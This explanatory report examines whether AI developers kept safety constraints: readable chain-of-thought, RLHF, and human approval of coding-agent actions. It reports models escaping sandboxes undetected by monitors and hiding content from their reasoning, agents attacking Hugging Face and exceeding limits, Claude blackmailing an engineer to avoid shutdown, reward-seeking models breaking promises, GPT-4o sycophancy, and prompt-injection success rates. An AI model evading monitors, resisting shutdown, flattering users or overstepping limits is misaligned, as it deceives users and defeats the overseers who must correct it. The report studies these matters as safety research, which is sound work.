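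*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that AISI now put Astra's limit without written steps at problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

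Another test helps show why readable reasoning matters. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor flagged nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

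The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting those, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape (0.45 × 0.36). AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure is weak evidence of how the released product behaves. Still, if monitoring a model's actions is becoming less reliable, losing the ability to read its reasoning as well would be more serious.

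OpenAI found that Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. Both results can be right, because most of OpenAI's comparison came from ordinary tasks on which the model had no instruction to avoid detection. AISI's result is more relevant to a model that is trying to avoid detection.

### Reading the reasoning after an accident

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. O'Keefe and Winter describe the attack in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) as a multiday effort to gain unauthorised access to Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened.

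A model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be failing on purpose, and its answers can look the same either way. OpenAI uses the model's chain of thought to investigate questions like this. Pachocki calls it extremely important for studying how models behave in situations unlike their training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring, which includes the chain of thought, to all work in which Astra uses tools.

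Readable reasoning still helps engineers find faults in a product that might otherwise harm the developer or its customers, and models still do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning. While these benefits last, we can't tell from OpenAI's use of readable reasoning whether the company would keep the constraint for safety alone.

### Are developers paying to keep it?

OpenAI says it limited the loop in Astra, which presumably gave up some of the efficiency a deeper loop would have brought, though how much isn't public. It also reports spending a significant amount of computation on monitoring. That computation goes toward using the readable text, and OpenAI could keep spending it while the text became less informative.

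A developer could trade computation for readability more directly. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations suggested that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computation. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per word and solves a problem in 100 words, for a total of 1,000 units. A small model that uses 2 units per word and needs 800 words would use 1,600 units, an alignment tax of 60% by Leike's way of counting. With Astra, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, towards a more capable model that writes less.

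OpenAI released Astra despite the drop because it judged the model better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI argues that good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring a second layer, which is reasonable if the model does behave well. But some of the evidence for good behaviour comes from reading the reasoning, and *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that such evidence is worth less when the text reveals less. This objection applies less to the count of flagged actions than to tests that look for suspicious thoughts. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, up from 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

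OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit or name anyone who would enforce it. The commitment covers monitoring in general, so OpenAI could let the chain of thought become unreadable without breaking it if another monitoring method worked.

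OpenAI is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly and on training models to confess to misbehaviour. Other researchers want to improve the chain of thought itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that rewards reasoning for retaining as much information as possible about the model's subsequent output. The method restored much of the monitorability of models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and it also helped with models they had not altered in this way. Asking a model follow-up questions about its reasoning can also help, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations.

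If such training works on the largest models, developers would have a reason to relax the rule against training the chain of thought. But a model might then learn to produce reasoning that only looks informative, which is the risk the rule is meant to avoid. AISI cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. It concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

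### Proposals for a shared standard

A company that accepts the disadvantages of readable reasoning when its competitors don't may lose business to them, which is why Kokotajlo asked for an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Researchers have proposed at least two measures for such a standard. One is opaque depth, which Redwood Research wants companies to disclose and which they can calculate from a design before training. Disclosure would reveal a move to long internal reasoning early, but it would not detect that a standard transformer had learned to write out less of its reasoning.

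The other proposal targets that gap. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover asked every leading company to publish, as OpenAI had done, how its models' ability without written reasoning changes as their pretraining improves. Neither proposal's figure directly shows whether a monitor would catch a dangerous act. Together, they could help outsiders tell whether a loss of monitorability comes from architecture or comes with better pretraining.

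Some people are also calling for laws. O'Keefe and Winter argue in the legal publication *Lawfare* that gains in AI capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants governments, auditors or international bodies to turn the companies' voluntary safety policies into mandatory conditions for further development. He was still asking for this in September, so OpenAI was evidently not yet bound by such conditions.

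As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have made a binding commitment to keep its models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues made their recommendations as individuals and stated that they didn't necessarily speak for their employers. OpenAI's rule against grading the reasoning and its promise of a limit are policies that the company can change. Adler's "red line" was an expectation that many people in the field shared, but nobody had the power to enforce it.

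### How much of the loss was chosen?

Leading models still write out their reasoning on hard problems, and OpenAI still reads it, but the text reveals less than it did a year ago.

Recurrent depth is the clearest case of a deliberate choice. Pachocki had put his name to a paper that warned about such architectures, and OpenAI then used a limited version of one. OpenAI's researchers maintain that the effect on monitorability was small, but Redwood Research suspects it was larger. The most direct way to settle this would be to train the same model with and without the recurrent loop and compare how well a monitor can follow each version.

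Much of the remaining loss looks like a by-product of developers improving pretraining to get more capable models, which turned out to need less written reasoning. OpenAI didn't set out to make Astra's reasoning more controllable either, and at the time of release it couldn't explain why it was.

But once OpenAI knew from the test results that Astra was harder to monitor, it could have delayed the model, gone back to an earlier version or kept it for internal use. It chose to release the model and publish the results. This roughly followed the procedure recommended by Korbak and colleagues, who had asked developers to weigh monitorability against other considerations. In this case, OpenAI gave the other considerations more weight.

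## What happened to training on human feedback once it had made chatbots useful?

As models improved, their written reasoning became less useful for oversight, but companies still use a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn text predictors into assistants. However, people now supply less of the feedback, and a company can use the same method to make an assistant more agreeable instead of better behaved.

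### How people's choices become a reward

OpenAI described the full procedure in its 2022 InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A separate reward model learned to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
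3. The assistant answered about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely, with a KL penalty to keep the assistant close to the model from step 1.

Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula fits the contractors' choices as well as possible:

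P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, it predicts an 88% chance that a contractor will prefer A. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no single set of scores could match all their preferences. The scores also leave out why a contractor chose an answer. It may have been accurate or it may have been flattering, and the reward model learns from both choices in the same way.

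### Why companies with little interest in safety wanted it

The contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT's output also contained made-up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising a text (21% against 41%). Even a company that cared nothing about safety would want these improvements. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' tasks, alignment was then a more cost-effective investment than larger models.

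Training on human feedback lowered scores on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The InstructGPT paper calls this an alignment tax and warns that companies may not adopt a technique with a high one. To reduce the loss, OpenAI continued some of the original pretraining on ordinary text while training the model on the reward. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, then rose above GPT-3's. Its reading comprehension and translation scores improved but remained below GPT-3's, and the contractors liked its answers about as much as before. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well, because it cut the reward substantially without fully restoring the reading scores.

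Training on human feedback made the models better by people's preferences but worse on several benchmarks. The preferences mattered more commercially, because the benchmarks mostly test classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers did with the models.

The safety gains were narrower. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but had no such advantage without that instruction. When asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI left refusing harmful requests to later work.

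### One method, two aims

A reward model can learn any preference that appears in its training data. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for harmlessness, and their assistant learned to avoid harm as well as to help. A developer could equally collect data on what keeps people talking. The InstructGPT paper noted that a customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

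A year later, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) described much the same approach at the chatbot company Chai Research. The team trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' interactions, then used it to discard low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and user retention rose by more than 30%.

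Chai's system had a learned reward but no reinforcement learning stage. Longer conversations may also be better ones, so the figures don't show that anyone was harmed. But a score based on engagement doesn't protect against replies that are both engaging and harmful. Chai clearly used feedback to keep people using its product, though it didn't abandon a safety constraint, because engagement was the project's stated aim.

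### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience is better evidence, because the company was already training ChatGPT to be honest and safe when it gave users' approval more influence on the training. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combined several reward signals, which measured things such as whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. An update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding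 sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores honest criticism at 0.8 and flattery at 0.5, while the signal from users' ratings scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, criticism scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. If they count for 40%, flattery scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60. Training then rewards flattery, although the primary signal still favours honesty as strongly as before.

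The updated model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could put people's mental health at risk. The company's standard test results had generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

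That trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured nearly the same thing. OpenAI's user trials look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Bai and colleagues checked whether their assistant was exploiting its reward model by scoring it with a second reward model trained on separate data. Even that check would not have helped much here if both sets of data came from users who enjoyed flattery.

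OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It didn't promise in either statement to stop training on users' ratings. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, but it still measures users' approval.

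The Decoder, summarising a later *New York Times* investigation, reported that return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success, and that a version called "HH" won the user trials because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly warned that HH was too sycophantic, but OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The newspaper's account implies that OpenAI was warned about the problem and gave more weight to popularity, while OpenAI's account implies that it mostly failed to recognise the problem.

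The trouble had started before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Restoring the earlier version therefore couldn't have solved the whole problem. Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

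### Models that learn what their grader wants

Even with better ratings, a model may learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model acts the same as one that has learned the intended aim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

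Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task.

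The models came from early and late stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 and had no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four stages of training and 14 sets of coding tasks, models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or the company's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less, so the shift toward the grader probably wasn't just a result of later models absorbing documents better. The increase was clear on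 some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

This is indirect evidence about RLHF, because the grader in the documents was automated and scored tasks with checkable results, and the models hadn't had the safety training a released product gets. Still, RLHF also trains a model against a grader. If an assistant behaves well mainly to get a high score from that grader, more feedback could teach it what graders look for without making it more trustworthy when nobody is grading.

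The grader is also now usually an AI rather than a person, according to Pachocki. He writes that developers reward a model for acting consistently with a preference model or a written set of principles, and he calls this very effective on average but brittle in unfamiliar situations. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits that their training should have taught them.

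### Changing what the feedback rewards

In June 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment on whether better-chosen rewards could improve a model's conduct more generally. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues selected 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier is real, and to answer well the assistant has to withdraw the claim.

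The team trained two models with the same amount of computation, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by the new conversations. The second model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and benefit, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It showed a statistically significant improvement on 30 evaluations and a significant decline on 3. Another model, whose 5% of new conversations covered only health, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

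Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained another model on the same mixed conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. Most of the benefit therefore came from the choice of reward.

The model rewarded for good traits also scored higher than the ordinary one on graduate-level science questions (76.2% against 71.5%) and on software engineering (30.5% against 23.4%). These scores show no sign of an alignment tax. But they don't show that rewarding good traits improved ability more than the best alternative would have, because the ordinary model hadn't seen the extra conversations. A model rewarded for helpfulness on the same conversations might have gained just as much ability.

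One drawback was that the new model refused more everyday requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5% before, or about 12 more per 1,000 conversations. On a test of emotional reliance, one of the concerns OpenAI had raised about GPT-4o, its score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, but its refusals on that test rose by 33 points. Refusals don't explain the overall result, since the new model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

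### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic found that human feedback on conversations hadn't prepared its models to act on their own. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this largely to a gap in safety training. Most of the relevant data for the Claude 4 models was ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task. That data had been sufficient while people mainly used the models for chat.

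The researchers tried several ways to fix Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved badly in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar situations, which cut the rate only to 15%. Choosing the examples with Anthropic's RLHF preference model was even less effective, probably because that model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations.

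Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The team got a similar result from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model itself faced no temptations in these conversations, so this is better evidence that the lesson carried over to new situations. The quality of the advice mattered, because the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave).

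Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had trained it on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had similar training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

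It is less clear how well these lessons survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that a small model kept its improvement through more reinforcement learning, but the additional training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Pachocki warns that a model with good general tendencies can learn to distort its reasoning when developers train it hard enough to achieve difficult objectives. The Anthropic experiment didn't test that kind of training, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards.

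### Was RLHF repurposed?

One objection is that companies couldn't have repurposed RLHF, because it was always a way to improve products as well as a safety method. InstructGPT's history supports this. OpenAI's alignment team developed the model as part of a programme to make AI systems act as people intend, but trained it largely on customers' prompts and put helpfulness first. When OpenAI later added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward, it gave more weight to an existing aim.

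"Kept" therefore describes the method as a whole more accurately than "repurposed". Developers still use learned judgments of a model's behaviour as a reward, although an AI now often makes those judgments. However, OpenAI weakened the restraint on flattery in GPT-4o, apparently without meaning to, and restored it within days. By the company's account, the signal that provided this restraint had remained in place but had less influence.

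Developers still benefit from RLHF. Pachocki calls rewarding a model for aligned behaviour a core part of making modern assistants, and no company selling an assistant would seriously consider offering customers a raw text predictor instead. In practice, developers now choose between different kinds of feedback, which don't all benefit them equally. Training a model to follow instructions still makes the product more useful, but in the trial of GPT-4o, users seemed to like the version with less restraint on flattery.

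OpenAI withdrew that version even though it had done well with users, which is some evidence that a company will restore a constraint even if doing so hurts its business in the short term. The evidence is weak because OpenAI acted after seeing how people responded to the full release, and by then keeping the update may also have been bad for business.

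## What happened to human approval of AI agents' actions as the agents improved?

Coding agents edit files and run programs on a developer's computer. Even an agent that usually behaves well after training on human feedback can ruin a day's work with one bad command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. By November 2026, most new sessions started with a second AI model deciding whether to allow such actions.

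Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own use of agents, such as agents deleting code branches from a server after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and trying to alter a production database. Anthropic says that asking for approval first "keeps users safe", so the approval requirement isn't a clear example of a constraint adopted for performance. But such losses fall mostly on the agent's user, so when mistakes were common, even a user who cared only about getting the work done had a reason to check its actions.

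### What a prompt costs and what it saves

An approval prompt saves time on average if

p × c × L > t

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, c is the chance that the user catches it, L is the time the mistake would waste, and t is the time it takes to answer the prompt.

Suppose an approval prompt takes 10 seconds to answer, an uncaught mistake wastes 30 minutes, and the user catches every mistake. If the agent makes 1 mistake in 50 actions, each prompt saves 36 seconds on average. With a better agent that makes 1 mistake in 1,000 actions, each prompt saves 1.8 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to answer. The break-even point is 1 mistake in 180 actions.

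Rare but very damaging mistakes make checking more worthwhile. If 1 action in 100,000 wipes out a database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild, preventing that is worth another 36 seconds per prompt. Most users would never see it happen, so checking would wrongly seem pointless to them. But the user also has to notice the one dangerous prompt after thousands of harmless ones. If they would catch it less than 28% of the time, preventing the disaster doesn't justify 10 seconds per prompt either.

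Asking people to approve only dangerous actions would save most of the time that approval takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Asking for approval of those alone would add less than a tenth of a second per action, averaged over all actions. But irreversible actions are hard to recognise in advance.

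### Sandboxes replaced most of the prompts

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents it as protection against risks such as hostile text hijacking an agent and making it delete files. The operating system lets the agent write inside its workspace and blocks network access by default, so the agent can do routine work without asking for approval. According to InfoQ (2026), the company reported 84% fewer permission prompts.

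In its documentation, Anthropic gave one safety reason for the change, which is that people who keep clicking "approve" may stop paying attention. It also gave two reasons that aren't about safety, which are that interruptions slow people down and that the agent can do little on its own.

A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent can reach, but it doesn't replace a person's judgment about whether an action fits the task. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a badly configured sandbox may protect very little.

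### Many users had already stopped checking

Even if a developer keeps an approval prompt, users can make it useless by no longer reading it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the agent made fewer mistakes or users paid less attention.

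Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off. About 43% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that in practice let the agent do almost anything, such as one allowing every Python command. OpenAI found similar rules among a "sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic.

Many people who do see the prompts pay them little attention. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests, though the study cautions that this may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about how they review an agent's code and its actions. The survey covered 203 users, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least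 one kind of action without a close look.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do (some reports involved both). The study counted only reported problems, so it can't show how often careless approval causes harm.

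Experienced users of Claude Code give up some checks but intervene more. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% to around 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures don't show that interruptions prevented the same accidents as approval prompts. An interruption can also come too late. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory, warns that small mistakes can spread quickly because agents move so fast.

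Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models only partly explain the increase.

People still review some requests carefully. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Many of these rejections are probably unrelated to danger. Reviewing a plan is still useful because a single decision can prevent hours of work in the wrong direction, and Anthropic has kept that form of approval.

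### Letting a second model decide

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier takes over the user's decisions. It was initially a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. At launch it worked like this:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo later.
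2. A fast filter checks most other actions and gives a yes or no. It errs towards blocking and stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on real traffic.
3. If the filter objects, the classifier examines the action again, this time reasoning in writing. This cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions it missed from 6.6% to 17%.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

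The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. Auto mode also ignores rules that allow every Python command, so it can be a stricter check than manual mode for someone who had such a rule.

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with 10,000 actions in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The sandbox allows 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user without Auto-review. Auto-review approves 713 of these and denies 7. Codex finds another way to proceed in 4 of the denied cases, so it interrupts the user only 3 times.

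Both companies give productivity as a reason. Anthropic reports that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users may have been more productive anyway, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing the prompts.

### The defaults in late 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By late November, it had extended this to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode, and everyone else can switch back to it.

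OpenAI recommends more human checks to its customers than it uses for its own staff. In September, *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide to permissions, recommended a mode in which the agent works freely inside its workspace and asks the user before going beyond it. Customers had to turn on Auto-review themselves, whereas OpenAI turns it on for its own staff and requires them to use the sandbox.

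| Arrangement | What happens to a dangerous command |
|---|---|
| The user reads each prompt | The user can refuse it |
| The user approves without reading | It runs |
| The user turns off all checks | It runs |
| Sandbox | It runs only if it stays within the permitted files and networks |
| Classifier | It runs if the classifier misses the danger |

Automatic review has spread beyond these two companies. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends an automatic mode for coding agents that need access to the user's computer. *Permission modes* from Snowflake, a data company, describes a classifier for the company's agent but warns that it "isn't a security boundary".

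Anthropic has dropped human approval of individual actions as its usual default and replaced it with another check, while OpenAI has kept it for actions outside the sandbox. Whatever the default, human approval was already a much weaker constraint for users who approved every prompt without checking it.

### Are the replacements as safe?

Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one permission prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the database example, a user who catches 13.6% of disasters saves only 4.9 seconds per prompt, half the time the prompt takes.

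The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The experiment is strong evidence that people miss dangerous prompts in long sessions, but it doesn't show how often a careful engineer would miss them on important work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different tasks. The figures also exclude harm in sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

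The 17% miss rate from March comes from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company has since improved the classifier, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

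Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested attacks that hid malicious instructions in material agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Even with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for some of the difference between those two settings.

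In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. This gap is a practical concern because OpenAI's agents had ignored some of their limits in the July attack on Hugging Face.

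The evidence favours automatic review over approval by an inattentive user. Nobody has published a comparison of either with attentive review of only the riskiest actions, which might be better than both.

### A loosening planned in advance

Anthropic announced its new default a week before the change began. Utah instead agreed in advance how human checks would loosen for an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

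The company, Nolla Health, can't change its safety procedures alone, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires every party to sign any amendment. The agreement also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. Coding companies don't need a comparable agreement to change their defaults.

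Even a planned schedule can miss rare errors. If the first 100 patients receive no harmful prescriptions, the true rate of harmful prescriptions could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. This risk may be acceptable for a short list of acne treatments applied to the skin, but much less so for a drug that could kill someone.

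Utah required physician review to protect patients, not to improve the AI's performance, so the pilot can't show what happens to a constraint when its performance benefit ends. But it shows that a regulator and a company can agree on how to relax a constraint before the company has results to cite. The agreement expires after twelve months unless the parties extend it, so the lighter checks don't become permanent by default.

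## What happened to such constraints in older engineering?

Most of the AI cases cover only a few years, and many of their constraints still bring some benefit. Mining, railways and computing have much longer histories, and some of their failures led to official inquiries whose investigators could question the people responsible. Few of these older cases pass the whole test, though, often because people adopted the constraint purely for safety or because its performance benefit never ended.

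### The Davy lamp

Coal seams release methane, which miners called firedamp. In 1812, a firedamp explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. Three years later, the chemist Humphry Davy designed a lamp whose flame burned inside a cylinder of fine wire gauze. *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* (Thomas, 2015) describes his experiments, which showed that firedamp needs a high temperature to ignite and that narrow metal openings cool a flame. Gas could therefore enter the lamp and burn there without igniting the gas outside.

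The safety lamp limited the light miners could use, but it let them work where they couldn't before. *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility*, a booklet for colliers printed by the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines in 1842, says that before the lamp, firedamp was "an almost insurmountable obstacle" to working many collieries. The main alternative to a naked flame had been the steel mill, which gave a faint light, could still cause an explosion and needed two people working it in turns. A simple Davy lamp cost 5 or 6 shillings.

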